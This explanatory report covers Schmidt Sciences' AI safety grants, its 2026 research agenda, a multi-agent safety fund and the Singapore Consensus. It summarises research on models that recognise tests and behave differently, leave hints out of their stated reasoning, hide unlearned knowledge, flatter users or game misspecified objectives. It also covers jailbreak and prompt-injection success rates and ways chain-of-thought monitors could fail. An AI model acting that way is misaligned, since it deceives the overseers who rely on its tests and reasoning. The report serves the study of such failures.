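Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon aim to improve models' explanations of their own reasoning. According to Stanford's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*, these explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Their project is probably the one listed on "quantifying, attributing, and improving" faithfulness, the degree to which explanations match the actual reasoning. One common way to quantify faithfulness is to alter the model's written reasoning, for example by changing a number halfway through its arithmetic, and let the model continue. If the final answer stays the same, the written steps may not have produced it. The test is imperfect, because the model may also have noticed the error and corrected it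 without writing the correction down.

Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study when, why and how LLMs show motivated reasoning, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). In people, motivated reasoning means favouring arguments for a conclusion they already want. A model might find more faults in a study when the user dislikes the study's conclusion. Its chain of thought could still be faithful, since the slanted steps may be what led to the answer, so checking only for faithfulness would miss the problem. The lab announced the award in April 2026, so some projects may have started well after the date Schmidt Sciences intended.

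Sijia Liu of Michigan State leads a project on unlearning, working with Atlas Wang of the University of Texas at Austin and Huan Zhang of Illinois. Unlearning makes a trained model lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, without retraining it from scratch. According to UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, the team wants to remove unsafe material from a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

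Liu's group had already shown why the reasoning needs separate treatment. In a standard unlearning method, researchers choose some texts for the model to forget and others for it to retain, then adjust the model until its internal activity on the first set resembles random noise, while its activity on the second stays close to what it was. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that a reasoning model treated this way could get the final answer wrong and still reveal the sensitive knowledge in its chain of thought. They therefore also pushed the model's activity on the reasoning text toward random noise, and used worked mathematics problems to preserve its general ability to reason. The paper appeared in June 2025, too early for the call to have funded it, and its acknowledgements list other funders.

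A clean chain of thought does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because the model may have only stopped writing it down. That would be bad for anyone who relies on reading the chain. Wang and colleagues did not test whether an attack or further training could bring the knowledge back, which would help show whether it had been removed or only hidden. Researchers were still working on the problem in October 2026, when *REDaCT* aimed to remove the forgotten data's influence from both reasoning and answers without harming performance on other data.

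The project on Hawthorne effects concerns models that behave differently when they detect a test. The name comes from factory studies in which workers supposedly changed their behaviour because researchers were watching. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), a Microsoft study, located internal activity associated with test awareness and turned it up or down. This changed how readily models complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models. The study's only known connection with the grant is that its title is very similar to the project's. It came out in May 2025, when Schmidt Sciences was due to invite full proposals.

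Test awareness also raises the question of whether a model's chain of thought faithfully reports its reasoning. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* considers a model that mentions in a fifth of its chains of thought that it may be in a test, and asks how far anyone can trust the other four fifths. The model may have recognised the test in those too, without writing it down.

### Teaching a model whose instructions come first

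The clearest published result is *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025). The paper acknowledges Schmidt Sciences without naming the call, but its title closely matches that of a listed project. It addresses conflicts between a user's request and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a company gives an LLM when building a product on it. The system prompt should take priority, but models often follow the user's request instead. Attackers exploit this with jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which insert new instructions into the text it processes.

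The team trained models to consider which instruction has priority before responding. It started with 7,192 exercises, none of which concerned safety. In each, the system prompt set a rule that a simple program could check, such as writing only in lower-case letters. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user requests so that they contradicted the rule. During training, the program rewarded answers that obeyed the system prompt.

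The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The reminder is a short instruction to think about the two prompts and put the system prompt first. In the two attack tests, the system prompt also contained safety rules.

| Test | Reasoning only | With reminder | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on conflicting instructions | 35% | 46% | 63% |
| Harmful jailbreaks that succeeded | 70% | 64% | 41% |
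| Prompt injections that succeeded | 56% | 49% | 33% |
| Score on a mathematics test | 93% | 93% | 94% |

Training on trivial formatting rules therefore made the model safer without making it worse at mathematics. Further experiments suggest that the reasoning mattered. The model scored only 45% on conflicting instructions when the team switched off reasoning during training, and 41% when the team gave rewards at random. This is decent evidence for the "opportunity" half of the call's question.

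More reasoning did not help by itself. Without the safety rules, Qwen3-8B complied with 78% of harmful jailbreaks when it answered directly and 87% when it reasoned first. Forcing the trained model to reason for longer also did not significantly improve its results on conflicting instructions.

The benefit may also be smaller for better models. The largest one tested, with 35 billion parameters, scored 91% on conflicting instructions with the reminder alone, and training added less than two points. Training did cut the rate of successful jailbreaks against it from 38% to 24%. For another model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the success rate of prompt injection attacks rose from 40% to 58%. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

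### Whether chains of thought can be trusted

After training, 92% of Qwen3-8B's chains of thought on conflicting instructions explicitly discussed the conflict, up from 68% with the reminder alone. Research since the call is mixed on whether such text shows how a model decides. FirstPrinciples, a science news site, describes experiments in which models received subtle hints involving unauthorised access to a system and often left them out of their stated reasoning, which would give a reader a false picture of where the answers came from.

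OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports more encouraging results. The test was whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought, which is a less demanding standard than complete faithfulness. Most leading reasoning models did fairly well, and longer thinking made them easier to monitor. Reading a model's chain of thought can also be far more effective than monitoring only its actions. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells reasoning models and monitors them this way.

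The two findings are compatible. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025), then a researcher at OpenAI, argues that today's LLMs have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks because of how they are designed. They can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text they produce, so on a long problem they have to write down intermediate results and read them back. Using a hint takes little computation, so a model can do it without writing about it, but a complicated plan to deceive its developers would be much harder to carry out without writing it down. Failures on easy questions are therefore weak evidence that monitoring would fail in the most dangerous cases.

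This argument depends on how developers build their models, and it may not hold for long. *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's paper on the same work, gives reasons to expect chains of thought to become less informative. Developers may reward shorter chains to save money, larger models may need to write less down, and training for other goals may accidentally change the chains. Korbak also warns of latent reasoning, in which a model passes numbers between steps instead of words, so a monitor can't read the reasoning directly. One of the 20 projects, *Faithfulness and Safety of Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studies this design.

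In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, recommended developing standards for measuring how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning, and considering the results in decisions about development and release. A developer that followed this advice might have to give up a cheaper or more capable design because its reasoning was harder to read.

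## The 2026 research agenda, its calls for proposals and the Singapore Consensus

For 2026, Schmidt Sciences broadened its focus from a single question about inference-time compute to much of technical AI safety. Its agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), is unsigned. Experts from universities, companies and non-profits informed it, but the charity does not name them, and there is no public evidence of what part Belinsky played.

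Schmidt Sciences compares the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, to alchemy. Developers add data and computing power, train for longer, and hope that good behaviour emerges. The charity wants research that would let developers predict how a model will behave, especially in conditions they have never tried.

### What a system steers towards

The agenda defines a system's "goal" by its behaviour, as what it reliably steers towards across different situations, including under pressure and in unfamiliar conditions. By this definition, a chatbot that praises every user's poems, business plans and medical theories has approval as its goal, whether the praise comes from planning, a crude habit or a role that the prompt suggested. Researchers would like to tell these causes apart because they lead to different predictions. A chatbot that plans to win approval will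 look for another way to please people if it can no longer flatter them, while one acting from habit may not.

This definition lets researchers study goals without first settling what happens inside a model. But nobody can watch a model in every situation, so any claim about its goal is a guess from a sample of its behaviour. Some models may also behave too inconsistently to have a goal. Schmidt Sciences accepts both limits, and wants to know when "goal" is a useful word for predicting behaviour.

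Misalignment occurs when a system steers towards something its developers or users did not intend. It can arise because the training objective is misspecified and rewards the wrong thing, or because the objective is underspecified and leaves several ways to earn a perfect score, in which case the model may learn a bad one.

Suppose a company trains an AI system to check expense claims. If the company rewards it for closing claims quickly, the objective is misspecified, and the system may learn to approve everything. If the company instead rewards it for agreeing with an expert auditor, the objective may still be underspecified. For example, if every fraudulent claim in the training data was for more than $1,000 and every honest one was for less, a system that rejects fraud and a system that rejects large claims would get the same score. They would then treat a fraudulent $900 claim differently.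 A better scoring rule fixes misspecification, but it wouldn't help here because the auditor's verdicts were already correct. The company needs more varied data, or a better understanding of which solutions training tends to favour. In practice, most objectives are both misspecified and underspecified.

### Forecasting, measurement and oversight

The agenda's first aim is to characterise and forecast misalignment. One question is which signals best predict that a model will misbehave once people use it. Candidates include details of its training, patterns in its internal activity, and its test results. Researchers could record hundreds of signals for a group of models, wait to see which models misbehave, and look for signals that distinguished them from the rest.

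There are too few frontier models for this to work well. If five of ten models later misbehave, a signal that flags five at random has a 1 in 252 chance of flagging exactly the right ones. A researcher who tries 500 such signals should expect about two to match perfectly by chance. Training hundreds of small models would help, but the researcher would then have to show that the signal also works on large ones. Some failures are also hard to anticipate from the training task. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on one narrow task makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways.

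The second aim is to build measurements and interventions that generalise, meaning they still work outside the conditions in which researchers developed them. Schmidt Sciences wants tests to have construct and predictive validity, and to stay informative even when developers train models to pass them. It also asks whether anyone can estimate the chance of a serious failure too rare to appear in testing.

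This is difficult because if a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which is 300 failures a day for a model that people use a million times daily. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take three million clean tests. Researchers can try to improve the estimate by measuring how close the model came to failing each time and extrapolating, but this assumes that the rare failures resemble the near misses. The calculation also doesn't hold if the model recognises the tests and behaves differently in them.

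The goal of interventions is to "control what AI systems learn (not just what they say)". The company in the earlier example could train its system to quote the fraud policy before each decision. The system's explanations would improve, but it might keep rejecting large claims and approving small ones.

The third aim covers oversight of systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and the risks from many AI systems interacting. Schmidt Sciences uses the term amplified oversight for methods that let a weaker supervisor, human or AI, judge a stronger system's work. In one such method, debate, two strong models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. The judge may be unable to check a 10,000-line program, but if one model claims that a particular line leaks passwords, the judge only has to check that line.

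In the agenda, Schmidt Sciences asks when weaker supervisors can train stronger systems and when they can't. Debate should work when a flaw is easy to point out. It may fail when the flaw depends on the whole program, or when the judge finds a confident falsehood more persuasive than a complicated truth. Researchers can already study this by letting the debaters read a document that the judge can't see, then measuring whether the debate makes the judge more accurate. Most work on amplified oversight has been theoretical, and Schmidt Sciences wants more experiments of this kind. It also wants oversight to continue after release, so that weaker supervisors can check and limit what stronger models do on their own.

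### Larger grants and more partners

Schmidt Sciences opened two calls of its own on this agenda and related work in 2026, and joined four other organisations in a third.

| Call | Deadline | Size of each grant | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time compute (2025) | 30 April 2025 | up to $500,000 | 12–18 months |
| Science of Trustworthy AI, tier 1 | 17 May 2026 | up to $1m | 1–3 years |
| Science of Trustworthy AI, tier 2 | 17 May 2026 | $1m to $5m or more | 1–3 years |
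| Interpretability pilot | 26 May 2026 | $300,000 to $1m | 1–3 years |
| Joint multi-agent fund | 8 August 2026 | up to $1m | 1–2 years |

The largest grants are now at least ten times the 2025 limit. In its main call, Schmidt Sciences is most interested in tier 2 proposals that could change what researchers believe is possible. It prefers teams from several labs, and for tier 2 it gives priority to projects that are clearly the lead researcher's main work. That should discourage well-known professors who already have many grants from applying for another large one.

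Grants of this size let a group work on a hard problem at scale, which the first cohort's grants did not, but fewer groups can receive one. The 47 projects of 2025 cost at most about $20 million. Manifund estimates that the programme will spend the same amount in 2026, which would pay for four grants of $5 million each.

The range of subjects is wider than in the 2025 call, but Schmidt Sciences is stricter about the kind of work it will fund. It excludes all policy work, safeguards such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and searches for new jailbreaks that add nothing to the science of robustness. Under these rules, an applicant with a project like Bengio's guardrail would probably have to present it as research on oversight. Schmidt Sciences also warns that proposals for new benchmarks are uncompetitive without a credible argument that the benchmark is valid. This seems wise, given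 the flaws that Kang and his colleagues found in popular benchmarks, including their own.

Successful applicants can ask for money to buy computing or for time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. They can also get help from software engineers and API credits from "frontier model providers". The first cohort depended on OpenAI for API access, so using several providers would make the programme less dependent on any one company.

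### Looking inside models for deception

The interpretability pilot is about deceptive behaviour, which Schmidt Sciences defines as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. The leading detection method uses probes. Researchers give a model honest and deceptive examples, record its internal activity on each, and train a simple classifier, the probe, to tell the two kinds apart. The probe can then monitor the model while it works.

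Schmidt Sciences wants methods that outperform those without access to the model's internal workings. This is a good requirement, because there is little reason to build a probe if reading a model's answers reveals a lie just as reliably. The breadth of the definition may cause more trouble. It includes false statements, misplaced confidence, selective omission, excessive agreeableness and tampering with evidence, and a probe trained on one of these may miss the others. The charity acknowledges that nobody has a universal detector. It may invest much more if the pilot makes progress, and it welcomes evidence that ordinary training works better than interpretability-based methods.

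### The joint fund for multi-agent safety

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) opened the third call on 11 June 2026 and promised up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's partners are Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI systems. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supports the fund.

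It covers agents that different people and companies build and run, with nobody in charge of them all. Suppose a thousand shops each instruct a purchasing agent to stock up whenever supplies look uncertain. One late delivery leads a few agents to order early. The others see stocks falling and order too, and a small delay becomes a shortage. Each agent followed a reasonable instruction, so a test of any one agent would have found nothing wrong.

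Possible remedies include circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply, and limits on how fast agents can act. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners also want research on how groups of agents behave, on infrastructure such as identity checks and reputation systems, and on ways to detect collusion. They emphasize realistic test environments because the other research is hard to evaluate without them. They exclude simple games that researchers cannot convincingly connect to real agents, and solutions that need a single overseer with authority over every agent.

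Applicants can request either up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. Schmidt Sciences manages the fund's operations, a larger role than it has in the Alignment Project.

The partners make a version of the public-good argument, expecting markets to solve some of these problems and neglect others. But they are not neutral about which problems matter. Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation each published one of the three papers that inspired the call, and Google DeepMind also develops AI agents. This doesn't make the research less useful, but it would help to know how much of the money came from Google and whether the company has a say in choosing the winners.

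Schmidt Sciences planned to decide on its own two calls in summer 2026, and Google DeepMind expected to announce the joint fund's winners in the autumn. Schmidt Sciences' full list of announcements, *News and Updates*, showed no awards from the three calls as of early October, and the selected news on its homepage, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, showed none as of late October. The homepage reports a $10 million award in October for research on AI and the humanities, about as much as the whole first safety cohort received. Some safety applicants may already have been told they won, since one winner from the 2025 call did not announce her grant until April 2026. If Manifund is right that Belinsky left in July, he left around the time Schmidt Sciences' own decisions were due.

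### The 2025 Singapore Consensus

Belinsky's name does appear on a different statement of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss what AI safety researchers should work on. A committee of eight, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University in Beijing, had prepared a draft. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio, and on more than a dozen other documents about research priorities. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the draft went through several revisions.

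*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) lists Belinsky among its individual contributors, the only one from Schmidt Sciences. The contributors took part in a personal capacity, and no passage is attributed to him. The published account of the process describes feedback and revision but no vote, so his listing does not show that he agreed with every recommendation.

The other contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, government officials, and academics from China and the United States. Agreement across such a group has some value, particularly between countries that compete over AI. However, the organisers set out to demonstrate "substantial consensus", according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The easiest way to reach consensus is to include most people's priorities without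 ranking them, and the document lists many topics with few rankings.

The Singapore Consensus divides technical safety research into three areas. Assessment means estimating how likely and severe a harm would be. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong. For an AI system that checks expense claims, assessment would include estimating how much fraud might get through, development would include testing the system on unfamiliar kinds of claim, and control would include flagging odd approvals and letting a person switch the system off. The areas are meant as layers of defence, so that problems missed in one can be caught in another.

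Song and colleagues also identify research that rivals could share without losing much of an advantage, just as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Examples include verification methods and reports of serious incidents.

### Overlaps and gaps

Most of the programme's 2026 priorities have a counterpart in the Consensus, though often in a different place.

| Subject | Area in the 2025 Consensus | Place in the 2026 programme |
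|---|---|---|
| Whether tests measure the right thing | Assessment | Measurement aim |
| Faulty training objectives | Development | Forecasting aim |
| Weaker supervisors of stronger systems | Control | Oversight aim |
| Failures among interacting agents | Mainly development | Oversight aim and joint fund |
| Interpretability | Development | Mainly the separate pilot |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | Control | Excluded |
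| Protecting open models from tampering | Development | Not a listed priority |
| Monitoring built into computer chips | Control | Not a listed priority |

Schmidt Sciences' agenda does not cite the Consensus, but the two documents share much of their literature, including work on flattery by chatbots, multi-agent risks and the control of untrusted models. Groups that read the same papers tend to produce similar lists, so the overlap should not be credited to Belinsky.

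The documents also treat goals similarly. Song and colleagues observe that nobody can inspect a model's goals directly and that its behaviour only sometimes fits a coherent set of principles, so alignment researchers mostly study behaviour. The agenda's definition reflects this focus on behaviour. But Schmidt Sciences puts much more emphasis on why training produces one solution and not another, a basic question that a university group can pursue for years. Most of what its agenda leaves out is practical tools, such as watermarks and chip-based monitoring, that companies or governments would have to adopt. That seems a reasonable division of labour for a funder with perhaps $20 million a year.

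A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, led to a new edition in July. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made societal resilience, previously a short subsection of the control area, into a fourth area, arguing that growing numbers of accidents and misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Resilience includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, patching software faster, and sharing reports of serious incidents. The programme funds little of this, although the joint fund's work on identifying agents falls partly within the new area.

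The new edition is closer than the old one to the programme's concerns about testing and oversight. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Bengio and colleagues also warn that developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, which leaves people struggling to check the supervision. The agenda's questions about tests that models can recognise and about amplified oversight concern these same problems.

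The 2026 edition does not list Belinsky or give Schmidt Sciences as anyone's affiliation. Many other 2025 contributors, including Kolter, are also missing, so his absence is weak evidence about his views or his work.
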